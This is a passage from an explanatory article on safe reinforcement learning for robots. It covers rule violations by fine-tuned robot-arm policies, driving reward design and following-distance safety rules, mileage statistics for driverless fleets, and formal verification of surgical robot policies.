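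Three of the models, tested without any training on these tasks, broke no rule in 78% to 83% of episodes. They also completed almost none of the tasks, and in many episodes they never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore separate two factors:

violation rate = share of episodes with contact × violation rate in those episodes

Contact here means that any part of the arm touches an object relevant to the task. The next table shows the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on 40 safe demonstrations per task:

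| Model | Episodes with contact | Violations when in contact | Violations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, off the shelf | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 21% | 18% |
| π0, off the shelf | 56% | 30% | 17% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 96% | 25% | 24% |
| SmolVLA, off the shelf | 33% | 51% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 89% | 42% | 37% |

SmolVLA's overall violation rate more than doubles after fine-tuning because the arm now acts in most episodes. When it touches something, though, it breaks a rule less often than before. Reporting only violations can make a useless policy look like the safest one, as with PPO-Lagrangian on the hardest level of Reach.

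The rate during contact is also an incomplete measure, because brushing against a cup counts the same as carrying out the whole task. The best single measure is probably the share of episodes that succeed without a violation, which ranged from 7.5% for SmolVLA to 29.8% for π0.5 among the fine-tuned models.

Peng and colleagues also report that 6% to 21% of each fine-tuned model's successful episodes broke a rule. This understates the problem for most kinds of task, because the majority of successes came from Clutter, where no policy ever broke a rule in simulation. Their published counts allow a comparison without it:

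| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe successes, all families | Unsafe successes without Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 191 (6%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| π0 | 30 of 192 (16%) | 30 of 58 (52%) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 25 of 118 (21%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| SmolVLA | 12 of 57 (21%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Outside Clutter, three of the four models that completed a task were more likely than not to have broken a rule on the way.

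More demonstrations of the same kind helped only on the easier tasks. When Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on 40 demonstrations per Clutter task instead of 8, its safe success rate rose from 64% to 80%. On Cabinet, where the arm has to put an object in a drawer, the rate never exceeded 4%. When the instruction included the safety rule in plain English, π0.5 broke the rule less often during contact on tasks that require closing a jar before lifting it, but more often on stacking tasks.

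### From simulation to a physical Franka arm

Peng and colleagues also ran the three strongest models on a physical Franka arm. They used one Clutter scene and a shortened Cabinet task that ended once the drawer was open. In half of the trials, they either changed the target's appearance or moved the objects. Adding up their counts for the three models gives these violations:

| Scene | Simulated episodes with a violation | Physical episodes with a violation |
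|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Cabinet, original | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Cabinet, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

Simulation predicted safe success much better than it predicted violations. It ranked the models by safe success in the same order as the physical tests in all four settings, and the correlation between simulated and physical safe success was 0.88. For the violation rate, the correlation was only 0.09. The violation totals on the original Cabinet scene were close only because the models' differences partly offset each other. GR00T N1.6 had 12 violations in simulation and 21 on the physical arm, while π0 had 9 in simulation and 4 on the physical arm.

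Some of the gap may come from the scoring, or from the physical scenes, which matched the simulated ones only approximately. A human operator judged the physical episodes because the automatic checks need data that only a simulator provides, and a strict operator would find more violations. But an operator also scored the original Clutter scene and found only 4 violations, so strictness alone can't explain the 53 found after the scene changed. A designer relying on the simulated Clutter results would have expected no violations.

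## What can a reaching task show about self-driving cars?

A reaching task can expose mistakes in an algorithm or a reward that would also matter in a self-driving car, but it can't show how safely the car will drive. Peng and colleagues found that simulation poorly predicted rule-breaking even when the physical robot was the same model of arm, and the difference between a two-link arm and a car is much larger. The closest thing to direct evidence is a comparison of the same methods on simple simulated robots and in simulated traffic. None of the robots was an arm, and the methods' safety rankings changed a great deal between the robots and the traffic.

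### What the arm and the car share

A robot arm reaching for a target and a self-driving car both have to make progress while avoiding obstacles, and neither can stop instantly. The car's policy chooses steering and acceleration from a continuous range, much as the arm's policy chooses torques. In both tasks, researchers can keep the safety cost separate from the reward. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator that many safe learning papers use, the car has to reach a destination without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) lists nine standard MetaDrive tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic.

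Most obviously, Reach lacks traffic. A flat hazard doesn't respond to the arm, whereas another driver may brake, swerve or close the gap the car was about to enter. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites these interactions as the reason MetaDrive is more realistic than the simple robot suites.

A car also has to use its sensors to estimate where everything is, while the simulator gives the arm its exact joint angles and target position. Traffic rules have exceptions, too. Crossing into the opposite lane is normally wrong, but it may be the right way around a cyclist who has fallen. The harm in a crash ranges from a scratched bumper to a death, while every step of contact with a hazard in Reach counts equally.

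### Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

A badly designed reward can cause problems for both a reaching robot and a self-driving car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks for rewards and applied them to 19 papers on learning to drive. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details.

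One way to check a reward function is to compare two cases where nobody would dispute which is better. Suppose one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. If the car that crashes earns a higher total reward, the reward function is wrong, regardless of which algorithm learns from it.

The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has this reward:

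r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Each Δ is a change since the previous step. The quantities are the distance travelled along the route in metres (d), the speed in km/h (v), the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 (c), and the shares of the car that overlap the pavement (s) and the other lane (o). Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h. If it crosses fully into the other lane halfway and is wrecked, its total is

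500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501

A car that stays parked scores 0, which is lower than the score for a car that crashes. A completed trip scores 1,003. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress.

Knox and colleagues could run this check on nine of the ten rewards, and seven preferred the crash. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

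The two rewards that passed still tolerated far too many crashes. One is for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a crash totals −10.1, waiting until time runs out totals −1 and a successful crossing totals 0.8. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

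which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six.

The other reward was the strictest of the nine, and it favours driving if the car covers more than 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American drives about 2,000 times as far per collision. (The total they print for a crash in this case, −515.71, leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The 1.02 km follows from the full penalty, so the conclusion stands.)

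The obvious repair is to raise the crash penalty. For the CARLA reward to favour parking over driving whenever the car crashes more than once in 500,000 km, the penalty would have to be about 500 million points, while a completed trip earns 1,003. With a penalty that large, a policy that still drives badly would learn not to move, as Pham and colleagues' two-link arm did when the collision penalty was 1,000. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

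A separate cost removes the need to choose a penalty, but someone still has to choose the budget. Allowing one crash per 500,000 km gives a 1 km trip a budget of 0.000002 crashes, which is far stricter than a budget of 25 steps of contact.

Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 papers reward habits that usually accompany good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research groups that described how they designed their reward adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably.

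Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward. It adds that some of the eight checks are impractical by hand, because nobody can work through every situation in which a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour. The parked-car check, however, takes only a few lines of arithmetic and works just as well for a robot arm. It would have ruled out Pham and colleagues' smallest collision penalty before any training.

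### A following distance instead of a hazard disc

Driving also needs a different kind of safety limit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns common-sense rules into formulas. For example, a car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

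For the rule about hitting from behind, RSS assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may even be accelerating during that time, and then it brakes only moderately. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the braking it guarantees afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

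Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². These values are only illustrative. The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore about 40 m. Changing one condition at a time gives very different gaps:

| Situation | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Both cars at 20 m/s | 40 m |
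| Both cars at 10 m/s | 14 m |
| Front car at 30 m/s, rear car at 20 m/s | 9 m |
| Front car stationary, rear car at 20 m/s | 65 m |
| Both at 20 m/s, response time of 1 s | 57 m |
| Cars approaching head-on at 20 m/s each | 131 m |

The last row uses a separate formula, in which both cars respond and then brake. It assumes that both brake at 4 m/s², although under RSS the car on the wrong side of the road may have to brake harder.

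A hazard disc has the same radius at any arm speed, and the cost starts only once the arm is inside the disc. The RSS gap changes with the speed of both vehicles, and a car that enters it still has time to avoid a collision. RSS also specifies how the car must respond. It may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe.

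Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that follows this procedure never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never drives backwards or brakes harder than b_max. Their proof goes from one safe moment to the next, since every unsafe period ends with a safe gap or a standstill. When several cars are nearby, the program calculates the permitted acceleration for each one and uses the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses both distance rules as formal models of moving cars and states their safety as theorems.

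The proof depends on its assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and the 40 m gap may be 5 m too short. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this risk, but every car in front would then be treated as stationary. The required gap at 20 m/s would grow to 65 m, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values. Sensor errors can also leave the gap too short. If the sensors overestimate distances by 10%, the car would accept a true gap of 37 m as safe.

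RSS is meant to guarantee that the car won't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. The question of who is responsible for a collision doesn't come up with a motionless disc.

For a robot arm, the nearest equivalent to a driving safety rule is the filter that ensures the arm can always stop. A reaching task with moving obstacles could test whether a program implements such a rule correctly. The Reach task can't test this because its observation doesn't include the hazards.

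### How many trips without a failure?

The RSS proof covers planning, not the whole car, so somebody still has to measure how often the car fails. If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

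This gives the 2.3% limit for the 128 evaluation episodes in CRAX. Many evaluations are smaller. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on simple robots and MetaDrive from three seeds with 20 episodes each. If all 60 episodes were failure-free, the limit would be 4.9%. But each seed produces its own policy, and the limit for a single policy with 20 failure-free episodes is 13.9%.

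Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths in 2016. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, it would have to cover

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

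Showing that the fleet is better takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54.5 deaths and the better fleet about 43.6. The second figure has a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the difference of 10.9 is 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for one-sided 95% confidence. According to the paper, such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes another method for fleets with ten fatal crashes or fewer.

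If a trip is ten miles long, 275 million miles is 27.5 million trips. A simulated arm could complete that many episodes in under two and a half hours at PPO's training speed on Reach, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a driving simulator is as hard as checking the car. A simulator that perfectly predicts one driving policy's accident rate can still miss crashes caused by a new policy. The new policy might, very rarely, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, but the simulated drivers might not get confused in the same way. They also point out that evidence from road mileage can go out of date, since any change to the planning software could introduce a new fault.

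### What driverless fleets have shown

Road data are now large enough to answer some of these questions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
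|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages in the first row imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 9, which would still be about 85% fewer. The total distance is almost the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so we can't tell from it whether the fleet's death rate is lower.

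The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark (15 against 404), while rear-end crashes were only 48% lower (88 against 169). This may be because a car can keep its distance from the vehicle in front but has little control over the one behind.

These figures come from the company's own analysis, though its methods have passed peer review and the crash reports are public. The benchmark leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

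An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Their overall rate of crash involvement was 68% lower, but this varied from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Together, these results are strong evidence that the cars are involved in fewer injury crashes where they operate. They aren't evidence for any particular safe learning method, because the figures describe a whole system of sensors, maps and software.

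### The same methods on simple robots and in simulated traffic

To find out whether results on simple robots carry over to driving, researchers need to run the same methods on both. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this with seven methods that learn only from recorded episodes. This suits cars, which can't safely experiment in traffic. The methods are tested on 21 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym and 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive. The robots roll, drive, fly, walk or swim, but none is an arm.

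BC-All imitates all the recordings, and BC-Safe imitates only those that stayed within the cost budget. CDT uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to choose actions that match a requested reward and cost. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ estimate the future reward and cost of each action. COptiDICE gives some recordings more weight than others.

In the table, a reward of 1 corresponds to the best recorded episode and 0 to the worst. The cost is divided by the budget, so a policy is safe if its cost is below 1.

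| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward | Bullet-Safety-Gym cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 | 3.29 | 0.74 | 3.11 | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 | 2.70 | 0.48 | 3.80 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
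| CPQ | 0.27 | 2.79 | 0.33 | 1.12 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 | 2.65 | 0.55 | 2.55 | 0.58 | 2.77 |

BEAR-Lag has the highest cost on Bullet-Safety-Gym and the second lowest on MetaDrive. Its reward on MetaDrive is close to zero, so its cost there is presumably low because the car makes little progress. CPQ follows the same pattern.

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. When the methods are ranked by cost, the correlation with MetaDrive is only 0.14 for Safety-Gymnasium and 0.18 for Bullet-Safety-Gym, compared with 0.68 between the two simple suites. Ranking by reward gives higher correlations with MetaDrive, at 0.50 and 0.77. These numbers are rough because they are based on only seven methods.

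Averages also depend on which tasks they include. BC-Safe's cost averages 0.58 times the budget over all nine driving tasks. Over the three tasks in the paper's main results, it averages 1.20 times the budget, because the cost on one of them is 3.25 times the budget.

Traffic may not be the reason the rankings change. The two simple suites both have a task in which a car drives in a circle without leaving a safe region, and Liu and colleagues call the definitions almost identical. BC-Safe's cost is 0.84 in Bullet-Safety-Gym but 1.38 and 3.38 in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. They suggest that the difference comes from Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps. If a change of simulator can do this to the same task, nobody can tell how much of the difference on MetaDrive comes from driving. (Rankings also change between tasks within CRAX, where the simulator stays the same.)

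*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compared two versions of a single method. The version that chooses actions partly at random did better on the simple suites, and the deterministic version did better on MetaDrive. The paper's explanation is that chance affects how the simple robots move, while MetaDrive always responds to the same action in the same way. Real traffic doesn't respond that predictably, so the version that did better on MetaDrive could still be the wrong choice for a real road.

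The cost budgets are another reason for caution. Liu and colleagues used budgets of 10, 20 and 40 on MetaDrive, and *Monotone Viability Learning* uses 10. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, a car with a budget of 10 may average ten violations per trip and still count as safe.

### Using an arm to rule methods out

A simple reaching task is more informative when a method fails it. If someone claims that a method keeps any robot within its budget, one two-link arm that exceeds its budget refutes the claim, and the test can take minutes. The cause, such as a wrong sign in the cost function, is also easier to find than it would be in heavy traffic, because a reader can check the arm's geometry and cost on paper.

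Some lessons from failures on a robot arm apply directly to cars. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm refutes the idea that a learned reward is safe to train on if it is highly accurate on recorded behaviour. That idea is not specific to arms, so a team with an equally accurate reward learned from recordings of human drivers would have good reason to test what a car does when it maximises that reward.

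But a failure on a simple task can also mislead. On Reach, a small change to the exploration bonus tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward, so a method may fail only because of its settings. Even a method that fails with good settings may do well at driving. An engineer who screened Liu and colleagues' seven methods on the two simple suites, keeping only those with an average cost below 1, would have kept only BC-Safe. CDT would have missed the cutoff by 6% on one suite and 4% on the other. Yet on MetaDrive, CDT was within the budget and earned more than twice BC-Safe's reward.

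## What can a reaching task show about surgical robots?

A surgical robot resembles the two-link arm more closely than a self-driving car does. It has to bring the tip of a tool to a point without touching certain tissue. A reaching task can test whether a method obeys that kind of geometric limit, but not what happens when the tissue moves, bleeds or tears. For now, surgeons deal with those problems. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that they still control operations in hospitals. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at Level 0, which means no autonomy.

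### The incision as a fixed pivot

In keyhole surgery, a robot's instruments enter the abdomen through small cuts, each lined with a tube. Each instrument is a long rod that must pass through the same point, called the remote centre of motion, however it moves, because sideways pressure would strain the abdominal wall. *LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023), a suite of 12 simulated surgical tasks, lists the four movements that remain: tilt, pan, spin and depth.

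In a flat plane, only an angle and a depth matter. If the incision is at the origin, θ is the rod's angle from vertical and d is its depth, the tip is at

x = d sin θ

y = −d cos θ

A straight instrument can reach a target 3 cm to the right and 4 cm down only at a depth of 5 cm and an angle of 37°. The two-link arm can often reach a target in two postures, so it can keep its elbow out of a hazard by bending the other way. If protected tissue with a radius of 1 cm is centred 5 cm from the incision, it blocks a wedge 23° wide, and the straight instrument can't reach anything behind it. To reach a target there, the surgeon needs another incision, an instrument with a wrist near its tip, or a way to move the tissue aside.

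Adding the incision to Reacher as a fixed pivot wouldn't work, because forcing the second link to pass through a fixed point removes one of the arm's two degrees of freedom. The fingertip could then move only along a curve. An arm that moves in a plane needs at least three joints to reach freely through an incision.

The pivot also complicates speed limits. An instrument that turns at 0.2 radians per second moves its tip at 1 cm/s when it is 5 cm deep and at 3 cm/s when it is 15 cm deep. To keep the tip at a safe speed, the rotation limit must be lower when the instrument is deeper.

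### Forbidden regions and force

Engineers can protect tissue with a forbidden-region virtual fixture, a software limit that stops the tool at the edge of a region. At the edge, the program removes the part of the commanded velocity that points into the region:

v_allowed = v − min(v · n, 0) n

Here v is the commanded velocity and n is an arrow of length 1 that points away from the tissue. If the command is 3 mm/s along the surface and 2 mm/s into it, the tool slides along the surface at 3 mm/s. This simple safety filter can correct a surgeon's hand movements as well as a policy's actions.

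A limit on position can't replace a limit on force. Suppose tissue behaves like a spring and pushes back with 0.2 N for every millimetre the tool presses in. Pressing in 5 mm then produces 1 N, but if scarring makes the tissue five times stiffer, the same movement produces 5 N. The robot or the surgeon has to sense the difference. Nordqvist reports that Intuitive, which makes the widely used da Vinci robots, announced in September 2026 that its da Vinci 5 had received European clearance for force feedback.

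The Reach task in CRAX covers only part of this:

| Surgical requirement | Can a two-link arm with hazard discs represent it? |
|---|---|
| Instrument passes through a fixed pivot | No, the arm has too few joints |
| Tool stays out of a fixed region | Yes, if the cost covers the whole arm |
| Tip stays below a speed limit | Yes, with a second cost |
| Force on tissue stays below a limit | No, the discs don't push back |
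| Protected tissue moves when the tool pulls on it | No, the arm can't move the discs |
| Blood or other tissue hides the boundary | No, the arm never observes the discs |

The fifth row probably describes the most serious omission. Suppose a scan before the operation shows a blood vessel, and the software forbids the tool from coming within 5 mm of it. The robot pulls on the surrounding tissue, which shifts the vessel by 8 mm. The tool can now cut the vessel without entering the forbidden region.

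Surgical damage also lasts, whereas a hazard in Reach is unchanged after the arm leaves it. Scheikl and colleagues point out that a wrong cut is generally irreversible and can endanger the patient, so a budget of allowed contact steps makes little sense for a scalpel.

### Surgical reaching from numbers and from images

LapGym includes a reaching task in which the policy moves a surgical tool's tip to a coloured sphere. The policy controls the tip's position directly, so the task leaves out the pivot. Other LapGym tasks include the pivot, such as one in which hooked instruments have to push the right spheres on flexible stalks.

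Scheikl and colleagues trained PPO on each version with eight seeds, for up to 10 million steps or 48 hours. When the policy received exact positions as numbers, it solved the reaching task and the other two tasks that test spatial reasoning. When it received camera images, it solved reaching with a target sphere of 20 mm radius but failed with radii of 8 mm and 3 mm. On the sphere-pushing task, the image-based policy's success rate ranged from about 30% with one sphere and one instrument to about 2% with five spheres and two instruments.

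A surgical robot would have to work mostly from images. According to Scheikl and colleagues, the endoscope, the camera inside the body, is the only readily available source of information during surgery, and programs that turn its images into exact positions are rarely practical. The Reach task leaves out the step of turning images into positions.

LapGym specifies safety through reward penalties for events such as unwanted collisions or leaving the workspace. Its reaching task is complete when the tip gets close enough to the target. A policy could therefore collide with something on the way, lose some reward and still count as successful.

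### Moving fat away from a kidney

Before removing a kidney tumour, a surgeon has to lift away the fat that covers it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated da Vinci arm to do this. The arm moves its tip to the fat near the tumour, grasps the fat and lifts it to a set position, moving in steps of half a millimetre along each axis.

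The policy observes eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, the tip's position, the current target's position and the distance between them. As in Reach, none of these numbers describes an obstacle. The policy can therefore learn where the spine is only from the penalties it receives. The anatomy comes from scans taken before the operation and is assumed to be correct.

The penalty is 1 for each step in which the tip leaves a safe workspace or the arm touches an organ. Pore and colleagues designed the workspace to keep the arm away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine, and ignored contact with soft tissue near the tumour.

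The paper's printed reward has a sign error. Before the grasp, the reward is −(kd − 0.5), where d is the distance to the tumour and k is a scaling factor. After the grasp, it is −kd, where d is the distance to the lifting position. An arm that waited just short of the tumour would therefore earn almost 0.5 per step, while one lifting the fat could earn at most 0. The text gives the range before the grasp as −1 to −0.5, which makes grasping worthwhile, so the program presumably used the correct sign.

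### Checking a policy without running it

Pore and colleagues then used formal verification, which checks a policy mathematically instead of running it many times. They wrote 11 limits on the tip's movement. Each limit is a range of inputs and an action that the policy must not choose for those inputs. For example, the policy must not move the tip further left when the tip is at the left edge of the workspace.

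For a range of inputs, the program calculates the highest and lowest score that the neural network could give each action. If the forbidden action's highest possible score is below another action's lowest, the policy can't choose the forbidden action anywhere in that range. If the score ranges overlap, the program splits the input range into smaller parts and repeats the calculation for each.

Suppose an input x runs from 0 to 1, the forbidden action scores x, and a safe action always scores 0.75. Over the whole range, either action could score higher, so the program splits the range in half. The safe action always scores higher below 0.5, so the program splits only the upper half again. It finds that the policy chooses the forbidden action when x is between 0.75 and 1. The violation rate is the share of inputs where this happens, in this case 25%.

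| Policy | Violation rate at the spine | Average over 11 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without penalties | 91.4% | 27.0% |
| Trained with penalties, halfway through | 32.0% | 39.3% |
| Trained with penalties, finished | 24.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained with penalties for three limits only | 0.0% | 14.5% |

The penalties reduced the average violation rate by almost 90%, and the arm performed its task about as well. The finished policy exposed 41% of the tumour's surface on average, compared with 42% for the policy trained without penalties. But the most dangerous result was at the spine, where the finished policy would choose the forbidden movement for nearly a quarter of the inputs. A policy with penalties for only three limits, including the one at the spine, did much better there but violated another limit for every input. Pore and colleagues suggest that avoiding one boundary may push the arm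 towards another, and that future training should give the more dangerous limits more weight.

The violation rate, which the paper describes as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, is such a bound only if the arm encounters all the inputs about equally often. If the arm spends most of its time in the unsafe quarter of the inputs, it will break the limit much more than 25% of the time. The finished policy rarely entered the unsafe states in 1,000 simulated episodes. This is reassuring, but verification was supposed to improve on this kind of evidence from trial runs.

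### Three verified policies out of 300

Two years later, much the same group applied verification to colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023), a simulated capsule moves forward at 3 mm/s, and the policy steers it up, down, left or right, or lets it go straight. The program divides the camera image into a grid of 16 squares and gives the policy only the brightness of each, partly because verification becomes very slow with large inputs.

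The capsule carries its own light, so a nearby wall looks bright. The four safety rules are based on this brightness. If the squares along the top edge have a brightness between 0.8 and 1, and the others are below 0.6, the policy must not steer up. The rules for the other edges work the same way.

During training, the cost is 1 for each step in contact with the wall, with a budget of 500. Corsi and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with PPO-Lagrangian. They trained 5,000 policies, selected the best 300 for each method by success and number of collisions, and verified each of them:

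| Rule | PPO policies that break it | PPO-Lagrangian policies that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steer up towards a bright wall | 300 | 221 |
| Don't steer down towards a bright wall | 246 | 198 |
| Don't steer left towards a bright wall | 80 | 53 |
| Don't steer right towards a bright wall | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that break no rule | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of the colon in every test, so success rates alone would not distinguish them. Verification showed that every PPO policy could steer up into a wall. In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 switched a policy from a safe action to a forbidden one, a fault that ordinary testing could easily miss.

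Verification also helps when researchers choose among many policies. If they test 300 policies and keep those with no failures, some will have passed by luck, which can't happen with verification.

However, Corsi and colleagues go too far in calling the three policies "entirely safe". The rules concern steering, not contact, and the training budget allows hundreds of contact steps per episode. The capsule also cannot stop, so when the top of the image is bright, it may satisfy the rule by going straight ahead and still press into the wall.

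### Does the proof apply to a patient?

Corsi and colleagues argue that verification can guarantee safe behaviour before deployment. Part of that guarantee carries over from the simulator. A neural network is a fixed calculation, so if it always picks the highest-scoring action, the same 16 brightness values will produce the same action inside a patient.

Those values may not show how close the wall is in a real colon. If fluid covers the lens, a wall could be close while the image stays dark, and none of the four rules would apply. The rules also don't cover an edge with a brightness of 0.7, or a corner where two edges are bright. Corsi and colleagues leave fluids, polyps, colon movement and lighting changes to future work.

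The kidney study has a similar weakness. Its limits are coordinates based on scans, so if the patient's organs have shifted, the proof applies to the wrong place. Engineers could widen the margins or update the coordinates during surgery, but safety would then depend on how well they measure the shift, which the proof doesn't cover.

I think the objection is right about patients, but verification is still useful. A policy that steers into a bright wall in the simulator has a fault that a better camera won't fix, and it is better to find that fault before testing on animals. The two-link arm is good for developing verification tools because its eleven inputs are close to the 8 and 16 in these studies, whereas even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs.

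### Gallbladder surgery on pig organs

The most advanced demonstration of surgical autonomy uses imitation learning instead of rewards and costs. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the duct and artery, a part of gallbladder removal. They report that it succeeded on all eight test gallbladders, which came from dead pigs and were not used in training.

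The system has two policies. One takes in camera images and outputs an instruction in words, and the other turns the instruction into movement. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the training data consist of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. Some begin with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, so the robot can learn to recover. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that appears to hold the same recordings, divides the procedure into 17 tasks.

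The page describes no cost, budget or forbidden region. The robot learns what to avoid from what the demonstrators avoided, so nobody can check its behaviour against a written limit, which was possible in the colonoscopy study.

A mistake counted as a failure only if the robot couldn't recover from it. The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one case the clip applier was heading for both tubes, and the higher-level policy redirected it to one. This scoring rule is sensible for a missed grasp, but it wouldn't work for a cut through the wrong tube.

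Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon could stop the robot and take over at any time, but nobody needed to. People did reload the clips and change the instruments.

Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, by the same calculation as for driverless trips. A robot that completes each task 99% of the time would complete all 17 tasks in a procedure without a failure only 84% of the time.

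Dead organs don't bleed or move with breathing, although the researchers used red dye to imitate blood. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, an earlier robot from Krieger's group operated on four live pigs in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. Neither experiment tested an adaptive robot on a live animal.

### Operations on live animals in 2026

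ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (July 2026) reported gallbladder removals in live pigs. A surgeon controlled the robots from a console, so they weren't autonomous. Failure meant having to switch to conventional surgery, which the team did not have to do.

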